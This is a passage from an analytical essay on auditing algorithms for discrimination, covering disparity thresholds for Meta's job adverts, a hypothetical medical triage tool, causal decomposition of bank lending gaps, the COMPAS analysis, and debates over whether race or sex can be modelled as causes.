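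Imana and colleagues argue that the settlement allows all this, but they don't show that Meta took advantage of it. When they ran pairs of identical adverts with and without the system, the system reduced the disparity, but the adverts using it reached fewer people for the same money. Splitting an advert's budget differently reached more people in every group at lower cost, so having a target was not itself the problem.

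A threshold designed for job adverts should count the people who see an advert at least once. Each advert reaches only a small share of users, so a ratio is more informative than a difference. If an advert reaches 2% of eligible men and 1% of eligible women, the gap is one percentage point, but men are twice as likely to see it. Missing one advert seldom keeps anyone from getting a job, but missing most adverts for an occupation might. A regulator could therefore require a ratio of at least 0.8 within each occupation over several months, and forbid Meta from meeting that ratio by showing the adverts to fewer people overall.

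Measuring each occupation separately keeps opposite gaps from cancelling out. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts in six countries. According to Ekklesia, 90.9% of the people who saw the mechanic advert were men, while 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher advert were women.

The comparison group is the hardest choice. If it includes every eligible user, differences in what men and women want to do will count against the ranker. If it includes only people who have clicked on similar adverts, the ranker's past choices will help to make its present ones look justified, because people can only click on adverts they were shown. Raghavan and Kim describe the same difficulty with software that searches a website for the ten best candidates. Nobody has applied, so the comparison group could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications,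 and the result depends heavily on which group is used.

MediaLaws reports that in February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute found that Meta had discriminated indirectly by sex in showing job adverts. The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The American reviewer was checking housing adverts against agreed numbers, so these findings don't contradict that review. They suggest that a company could meet one regulator's threshold and still be breaking the law elsewhere.

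### A medical triage tool

Suppose hospitals use software to sort patients into an urgent queue and a routine one. Putting a healthy patient in the urgent queue wastes time and makes others wait, but putting a seriously ill patient in the routine queue could kill them. The hospitals might tolerate a gap of several percentage points between groups of patients in the rate of the first error, but they need a much smaller gap for the second.

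Each year the hospitals see 5,000 seriously ill patients from each of two groups, A and B. Before the software is used, the regulator consults doctors and patients and decides that neither group should have more than 25 extra missed cases a year. The margin is therefore 25/5,000, or half a percentage point.

After a year, the software has missed 200 seriously ill patients in group A and 250 in group B, or 4% and 5%. It sent the other 96% and 95% to the urgent queue, a ratio of 0.99, so it passes the four-fifths rule. It would also pass with a 5-point margin like Anterior's. But the 1-point gap, which amounts to 50 more missed patients in group B, is twice the regulator's margin.

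The 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. It extends from below half a point to well above it, so an auditor could not yet certify a violation, and the hospitals could not claim parity. The result is still strong enough to serve as a warning. Having doctors review the 250 missed cases would be a small burden compared with waiting another year for a more precise estimate.

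A strict margin requires a lot of data. Even if the software missed exactly 5% of each group, the hospitals would need more than 10,000 seriously ill patients per group to show that the true gap was below half a percentage point. Until then, they should report the result as inconclusive rather than widen the margin. They would also have to follow up people in the routine queue, because otherwise they would never learn about many of the patients the software missed.

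The margin need not be the same in both directions. If doctors already tend to diagnose group B late, the regulator might tolerate fewer extra missed cases in group B than in group A. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) provides a statistical test for such limits.

### Manipulation and comparison

Defenders of fixed thresholds can object that all these choices let people negotiate the standard once they know the result, and produce audits that nobody can compare. A published number is meant to prevent both problems.

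Jafta and colleagues reply that regulators should standardise the procedure and let the threshold vary. They would record the declarations in a time-stamped plan before anyone examines the outcomes, as medical researchers register a trial before running it. The auditor would also report the verdict under slightly stricter and slightly looser declarations, so that readers can see whether a tool passes only with the grid its maker wanted.

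This works well against haggling after the results are known, but less well against a company that has already calculated the disparity. A vendor usually holds its own data and can do that privately before it proposes a margin. To prevent this, the regulator has to set the margin itself or the auditor has to use decisions that the tool has not yet made. Raghavan and Kim doubt that audits can be fully standardised, because employers and their tools differ too much. For example, a regulator could not test every tool on one common data set, because some tools score video interviews and others score questionnaires.

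A fixed number doesn't prevent manipulation either. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on their targets to a tenth of a percentage point, and the opportunities for evasion were in what the targets counted. A regulator has to decide what to count anyway, so also setting a margin for each kind of task is a small extra step.

Comparing tools is the easier problem, because it doesn't require a common threshold. If auditors publish the number of people in each group, the error rates and the confidence intervals, a customer can compare two triage tools directly, or apply a stricter margin than the regulator did. Comparing a triage tool with a job-advert ranker would be of little use, even if both had to meet the same threshold.

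The more serious drawback of flexibility is delay. A crude threshold that applies today may protect more people than a careful procedure that is never adopted. Colorado requires life insurers to report how they test for unfair discrimination, but according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, the state had not adopted rules on what the tests should be. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* says the state has since excused life, car and health insurers from describing any tests until it adopts those rules.

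### A fixed screen followed by judgement

A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed first screen and examining only the tools whose disparities are both large and statistically significant. To suit different tasks, the screen could count a disparity as large if the worse-off group succeeds less than four-fifths as often as the other group or fails at least 1.25 times as often.

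This screen would flag the employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, provided it had more than about 40 applicants from each group. It would also flag the triage tool, which missed seriously ill patients in group B 1.25 times as often. It would not flag the company that selected 30.0% of men and 29.5% of women, or the firm with 10 applicants of each sex. This seems a sensible way to decide which ordinary hiring tools to investigate first, since there are many to check and a short delay does limited harm.

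The two-stage arrangement is riskier where a missed problem could do great harm, because a tool that wrongly passes the screen never gets a full audit. If the triage software had missed 10% of group A and 12% of group B, the ratio would be only 1.2 and the software would pass the screen, despite 100 extra missed patients. Tools used for life-or-death decisions should go straight to a full audit with their own margin.

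If a regulator used the borrowed threshold as a first screen in Jafta and colleagues' two cities, it would flag City A, and a closer look would then clear it. City B would pass the screen, so nobody would examine it further. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would catch City B, but a fair system in City A scores 0.0455 on average and would usually fail. For decisions spread across a city, the regulator would do better to calibrate the threshold locally from the start. Local calibration takes only some extra computing once the auditor has mapped the city.

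## What causal analysis of a disparity can establish

When a tool fails a screen or a full audit, someone has to find out why. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) distinguishes determining whether a disparity exists from understanding why it exists. Selection rates and a confidence interval are enough to determine whether there is a disparity. Explaining it also requires assumptions about causes, and the reliability of the explanation depends on them.

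### From a flag to an explanation

An investigator, who may work for the developer, a regulator or a claimant, can proceed in seven steps:

1. Check the records and rule out chance.
2. Find the stage of the process and the features of applicants that produce the gap.
3. Draw a diagram of the routes that could connect group membership with the decision.
4. Declare which routes are justified, and why.
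5. Estimate how much of the gap each route carries.
6. Work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the answer.
7. Repair the practice, justify it or replace it.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two ethnic groups and approves 60% of group A's and 48% of group B's. An investigator first checks for duplicate applications, missing decisions and people recorded in the wrong group. The next step is a significance test, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes in place of a hand-picked threshold. The test rules out chance, which would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times.

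The bank's process has two stages. An identity check passes 90% of each group, and a credit score then approves 67% of the remaining applicants from group A and 53% from group B. The whole gap therefore arises in the scoring. To find the features responsible, the investigator can rerun the score with one feature removed at a time and see how far the gap shrinks.

Analysts should draw the diagram and make the declaration before estimating the routes, for the same reason that a regulator should choose a margin before seeing the results. *Fair Enough?* (2023) recommends discussing the variables and their roles before considering which fairness metric to compute.

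### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The size of a gap does not show what caused it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) shows this with two invented versions of the Berkeley admissions. In one, the university ignores sex, but science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments admit 10%, and 70% of men apply to science compared with 50% of women. In the other, the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women, whatever department they choose. The gap is 14 percentage points in both. Even with unlimited data, the gap alone could not distinguish the two versions, though data on departments could.

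Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide a gap into three parts. They start from a diagram of the group G, the decision D, mediators W and confounders Z. Mediators are characteristics that group membership may affect and that in turn affect the decision, such as a loan applicant's payment record. Confounders are characteristics that go along with group membership without resulting from it, such as the region where an applicant lives. The three parts of the gap are the direct effect of G on D, the indirect effect through W, and a "spurious" association through Z.

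Let D(B) be the decision an applicant would receive if her group were B, and D(B, W(A)) the decision if her group were B but her payment record were what it would have been in group A. The three effects are

direct effect: DE = P(D(B, W(A)) = 1 | G = A) − P(D(A) = 1 | G = A)

indirect effect: IE = P(D(B, W(A)) = 1 | G = A) − P(D(B) = 1 | G = A)

spurious effect: SE = P(D(B) = 1 | G = A) − P(D(B) = 1 | G = B).

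The direct effect changes how the bank treats members of group A while leaving their records alone. The indirect effect changes only their records. The spurious effect compares the two groups as they are, supposing that everyone's group were B, so that only their backgrounds differ. Together they give the gap exactly:

P(D = 1 | G = B) − P(D = 1 | G = A) = DE − IE − SE.

The minus signs are there because DE measures a change from A to B, while IE and SE measure changes from B to A. In a linear model, an effect has the same size in either direction, so if all three are measured from A to B, the formula becomes a sum.

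Nobody can observe the same person in both groups. But if the diagram leaves out no common cause, the investigator can estimate the effects from ordinary records. For the direct effect,

DE = Σ [P(D = 1 | G = B, w, z) − P(D = 1 | G = A, w, z)] × P(w, z | G = A),

where the sum runs over all combinations of record and region. This works like Gaebler and colleagues' comparison of matching files, but it weights the differences by the proportions found in group A.

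### A 12-point gap with no direct effect

Suppose the bank approves applicants at the following rates, regardless of group. It is more cautious in the south because the main employer there has closed.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 80% | 70% |
| A missed payment | 30% | 20% |

In both regions, 68% of group A and 50% of group B have missed no payments. The south is home to 40% of group A and 70% of group B. These figures produce the approval rates of 60% for group A and 48% for group B.

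The direct effect is zero, because applicants with the same record and region have the same chance of approval. Missed payments are 18 percentage points more common in group B, and each lowers an applicant's approval probability by 50 points, so missed payments account for 18% × 50 = 9 points of the gap. Living in the south is 30 points more common in group B and lowers approval probability by 10 points, so region accounts for the other 3. In the formula, −12 = 0 − 9 − 3.

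The zero is evidence against the claim that the bank approves fewer people from group B because of their ethnicity. Some loan officers could still have rejected applicants for that reason. The bank could also have adopted the payment rule in order to exclude group B, which would be intentional discrimination even if it applied the rule to everyone.

All 12 points could still involve indirect discrimination. Under British or EU law, the bank might have to justify both rules. It could not defend the regional rule by calling its effect "spurious", because that means only that ethnicity did not cause people to live in the south. After *Essop*, claimants need not explain why more of their group live there. Zhang and Bareinboim themselves give redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods, as an example of discrimination through a spurious effect.

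In the United States, federal agencies now read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination, so a claim based on effects would need another law, such as the Fair Housing Act if the loans were mortgages. The bank's impact ratio of exactly 0.8 helps it little. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that the lending statute does not adopt the four-fifths rule.

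### No gap, but a direct penalty

A second bank ignores region and approves 50% of each group. Its approval rates for applicants with the same payment record are nevertheless different.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 70% | 66% |
| A missed payment | 20% | 16% |

Applicants from group B face a 4-point penalty whatever their record. Their better records offset this penalty in the total. In group B, 68% of applicants have missed no payments, compared with 60% in group A, and this advantage is worth 8% × 50 = 4 points. The two banks' gaps decompose as follows, in percentage points.

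| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gap (B minus A) | −12 | 0 |
| Direct effect, A to B | 0 | −4 |
| Indirect effect, B to A | +9 | −4 |
| Spurious effect, B to A | +3 | 0 |

The second bank's indirect effect is negative because moving from group B's records back to group A's would lower the approval rate.

If ethnicity is the reason for the penalty, the second bank is discriminating directly, and equal totals are no defence to a claim by an applicant it treated worse. It rejects about 40 in every 1,000 people from group B whom it would have approved had they been from group A. An applicant who sued would still have to persuade a court that she was one of the 40. But a claim that the bank's whole process has a disparate impact on group B would fail at the first step, because there is no overall disparity.

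Detecting the penalty takes more data than detecting the first bank's gap. A 95% confidence interval for the penalty would run from about 0 to 8 points with 1,000 applicants from each group, and from about 3 to 5 points with 10,000 from each.

Offsetting effects can be much larger than this. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, a direct effect of 81 points and an indirect effect of 80 points nearly cancelled out, leaving a gap of less than 1 point. The direct effect can itself average to zero. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. An investigator should therefore also estimate the direct effect within subgroups.

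### The business necessity set

Someone still has to decide which effects are acceptable. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use the term "business necessity set" for the causal routes that the law or society accepts as relevant to the decision. Group membership must not affect the prediction through any route outside the set, and its effect through a route inside the set may be only as large as its effect on the real outcome through that route. If payment records account for a 5-point difference in how often the groups repay, they may account for a 5-point difference in predicted repayment, but not an 8-point difference.

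This test leads to equal selection rates when the set is empty and to predictive parity when it contains every route. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that these two standards, which generally cannot both hold, are ends of a spectrum. This helps show what people disagree about, but they still have to agree on which routes belong in the set.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the test to COMPAS, the criminal risk score from Broward County. They imagined a court that allowed racial differences arising from defendants' age and sex but not those arising from their criminal records. The table shows the effects for non-white defendants compared with white defendants, in percentage points, with signs changed so that the three parts add up.

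| | In the predictions | In actual reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Through criminal records | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Through age and sex | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The direct effect and the effect through criminal records should both have been zero in the predictions, but neither was. The effect through age and sex passed because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that their choice of set was arbitrary. If the court had accepted criminal records, the test would have compared 7.7 with 5.1.

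They conclude that the direct effect violates the law on disparate treatment, but the figures cannot establish that. They describe race as one of the score's inputs, but ProPublica reported in 2016 that the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race. The direct effect in a decomposition includes every route that the diagram leaves out. Some or all of the 6 points may therefore have come from answers to other questions, and could reflect indirect discrimination or a legitimate difference in risk.

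A cut-off can also widen a disparity when it turns a score into a decision. A cut-off of 80% rejects an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying and approves one with an 81% chance, though the two are almost equally good risks. Suppose payment records justify a 5-point difference between groups in predicted repayment, and the cut-off turns it into a 9-point difference in approvals. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes two standards. The extra 4 points count against the bank under "weak" business necessity, which does not allow the cut-off to add to the difference, but not under "strong" business necessity. A court that accepts payment records as relevant should therefore also say whether it accepts the cut-off's effect.

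### Four ways of looking for the cause

Decomposition is one of several methods, and investigators often choose a cheaper one.

| Method | What the investigator does | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input test | Changes the group recorded in a tool's input and nothing else | Whether the tool uses that field | Stand-ins for the group, such as surnames, and unjustified rules |
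| Matched applications | Sends equivalent applications with different names | Whether a sign of group membership changes real decisions | Unjustified rules that apply to everyone |
| Adjusted regression | Compares recorded applicants with the same characteristics | The gap that those characteristics leave unexplained | Unrecorded reasons, and bias in the characteristics themselves |
| Causal decomposition | Combines the records with a diagram | The share of the gap on each route | Routes and causes missing from the diagram |

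The first bank would pass an input test even if its regional rule had no justification. The second bank's result would depend on how the penalty got into the score. If the software reads a field marked "ethnicity", changing that field would reveal the full 4-point penalty. If it has learned to mark down certain surnames, changing the ethnicity field would not affect the score, but an experiment that varied surnames would reveal the penalty.

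The two experimental methods have an important advantage over the others: the investigator makes the change, so we don't have to guess whether something unrecorded explains the result. An adjusted regression can estimate the direct effect if it includes the right characteristics. Like the formula for DE, it relies on the assumption that no common cause is missing.

### An audit of individual decisions

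All these methods produce averages, which are of limited use to a rejected applicant. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes an input test that examines one decision at a time. It is meant for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to screen applications. The auditor scores a candidate, changes the protected characteristics and their close stand-ins to those of a privileged group, and scores the candidate again. The difference between the two scores is the number of points those characteristics added or removed. If the decision also changes, the audit flags it and lists the characteristics that contributed most.

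Barach had no access to a commercial system, so he trained simple models on public data instead. The main data set, Adult, contains American census records, and he treated an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the candidate. The model advanced 12.8% of 14,653 people, and its impact ratio was 0.08 for women and 0.39 for non-white people. The audit flagged 8.0% of the decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections of people whom the model would have advanced if they had had the privileged characteristics.

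When Barach ranked decisions by the size of the change in score, the top 5% contained 55% of these wrongful rejections. Reviewing people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group found 6% with the same effort. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Barach defines a wrongful rejection by the same rescoring that produces the ranking. An auditor who has rescored everyone doesn't need a ranking and could simply list the 0.9%.

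The remaining flags, 7.1% of all decisions, are for people who advanced but would have failed if they had had the supposedly privileged characteristics. The kind of model Barach used would produce no such cases if it favoured the privileged value of every characteristic, so it evidently did not favour that value for at least one. Age is a likely candidate, since people over 40 tend to earn more.

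Barach reports that reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45. By his figures, the reversals would reject about eight people for each one they advanced, and roughly halve the number who succeed. He recommends sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer instead. He also attributes the remaining disparity to features such as education and working hours, which are correlated with sex and race. The audit can't establish whether an employer is justified in using those features.

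Barach describes the method as "model based, not causal" and a flag as a signal for review. The method could be useful within those limits. In one example, a candidate who scored 28 and failed would have scored 66 with the privileged characteristics. This is strong evidence about how the software treated that candidate, regardless of why incomes are unequal.

### Hidden causes

The second bank might reply that its loan officers noticed something the investigator's data do not contain, such as whether an applicant's job is temporary. The reply is plausible only if the hidden factor is strong enough. In a simple linear model,

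error in the direct effect = effect of the hidden factor on approval × difference between the groups in how common it is,

where the difference is between applicants with the same payment record. If a temporary job lowers the chance of approval by 25 points, such jobs would have to be 16 points more common in group B to explain the 4-point penalty. For comparison, a missed payment lowers the chance by 50 points, and the groups differ by 8 points in how many people have one. The bank should be able to show from its files whether temporary jobs differ by twice that much.

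A hidden factor could also conceal discrimination at the first bank. Suppose large savings raise the chance of approval by 20 points and are 20 points more common in group B among otherwise similar applicants. The estimated direct effect would then be zero even if the bank penalised group B by 4 points. An investigator who finds no direct effect should therefore do this calculation too.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates such calculations for fairness metrics. The investigator adds a suspected flaw in the data to a diagram and chooses how severe it might be. A program then finds the highest and lowest values of the metric that are consistent with the data. The paper considers outcomes that measure the wrong thing, records that cover only people selected earlier, and the decision-maker's policies that affect the outcome. For example, if a bank charged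 one group higher interest, more of that group would miss payments, and the bank's records would appear to justify rejecting its members.

They looked for these three flaws in 14 data sets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. Every data set had at least one flaw, and about 60% had all three. When they allowed for realistic flaws, the range of possible values for the fairness metrics was often too wide to be informative. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust, and predictive parity was the most fragile. This is a problem for anyone who prefers metrics that account for qualifications, because those metrics are also more sensitive to errors in measuring qualifications.

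### Disagreement over the diagram

An investigator can sometimes learn part of a causal diagram from data, but different methods can give different answers. *Causal Humility* applied three standard algorithms to the Adult census data. The first found a direct link from sex to income and several indirect ones. The second found a direct link from sex but no path from race. The third could establish only a path from marital status and left the others unresolved. An analyst who used only the second might report that race has no effect on income, but the result shows only that one algorithm found no such path among the recorded variables.

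*Causal Humility* recommends recording the assumptions behind each claim and labelling the claim, rather than the whole causal diagram, as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. This is sensible because people who disagree about a diagram may still agree about much of what follows from it.

In the first bank's case, a critic might argue that earlier housing discrimination pushed group B into the south, so region is a result of group membership and should count as a mediator. The 3 points would then move from the spurious effect to the indirect effect. The direct effect would stay at zero, because its formula compares people with the same record and region whether or not region is called a mediator. The disagreement therefore affects the claim that 3 points are spurious, but not the claim that the bank treats similar applicants alike.

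Leaving out a variable is more serious. Without payment records, the investigator would find a direct effect of −9 points and might accuse the bank of direct discrimination. People can also agree on every arrow in the causal diagram but disagree about which routes are justified, and more data would not settle that disagreement.

The bank can measure each rule's effect on the gap without a diagram of society, by rerunning its own software on the same applications with that rule removed. If it drops the regional rule, the gap falls from 12 points to 9. If it drops the payment rule instead, the gap falls to 3. These results hold for these applicants whatever caused their records or brought them to the south, and they establish the causal link that a claim of indirect discrimination requires. They do not predict how many borrowers would repay under the new rules or who would apply next year.

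### Whether race or sex can vary on its own

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to including sex or race in causal diagrams at all. Such a diagram assumes that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which could change while the others stayed the same. An arrow from sex to choice of department therefore treats sex as a trait that exists apart from the pattern of men and women choosing different subjects.

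Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake, and compare it with a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in the resurrection. The diagram implies that Catholicism would be otherwise unchanged if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, even though Mass and the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in society, so an analyst who subtracts it removes part of the thing under study. They extend the objection to adjusting for characteristics correlated with a group, and to most interpretations of experiments with matched applicants.

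Plečko and Bareinboim reply that nobody intends to literally change anyone's race or sex, and that the formal language still lets people reason about such alternatives. This addresses whether the change is practical, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that it isn't clear what the alternative means. They readily agree that one can imagine changing a feature for a particular person.

Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, offer a better reply, though only for some questions. They separate a person's actual race from the input that represents it in a system. A person of a different race might also have had a different spouse, address and job, and they do not try to model those differences. They change only the input, which is a well-defined operation on software.

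A similar reply can be made for matched applications. Changing the name on a CV does not isolate race from everything that people associate with it. But if employers respond differently to the two names, they are treating applicants differently because of what the names suggest, which is what the law on direct discrimination is concerned with. The experimenter should claim only to have measured the effect of the name on employers.

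The objection is more serious for a decomposition. The statement that payment records account for 9 points can still describe how the first bank's rule affects two groups with different records, but it becomes doubtful as a claim about how ethnicity alone would have affected somebody's finances. The objection is also a good reason not to treat a route as harmless merely because it passes through people's choices, such as the choice of department at Berkeley.

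### Repair, justify or replace

An investigator who has found the causal routes behind a disparity can compare remedies before anyone adopts them. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, blocking the direct route reduced a 35-point gap only to 28 points, while blocking the spurious route reduced it to 12. Someone who wanted a smaller gap would therefore block the spurious route, but would still have to block the direct one if they had found direct discrimination.

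The first bank should show that missed payments predict default, using loans whose interest rates did not depend on the borrower's group. It can drop region if region adds little to the score's accuracy. It can also look for a more lenient payment rule, such as ignoring a missed payment after one year instead of two. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) suggests measuring how much rejected applicants in each group would have to change to be approved. It treats a difference between groups as a reason to check whether the bank could reduce the burden without materially weakening its standards. It does not treat the difference by itself as evidence of unfair treatment, because one group may be further from the cut-off for reasons related to repayment.

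The second bank's decision is simpler. It should remove the 4-point penalty unless it can explain it. Removing the penalty would raise group B's approval rate to 54% and leave group A's at 50%. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would see parity replaced by a 4-point disparity and conclude that the bank had become less fair.
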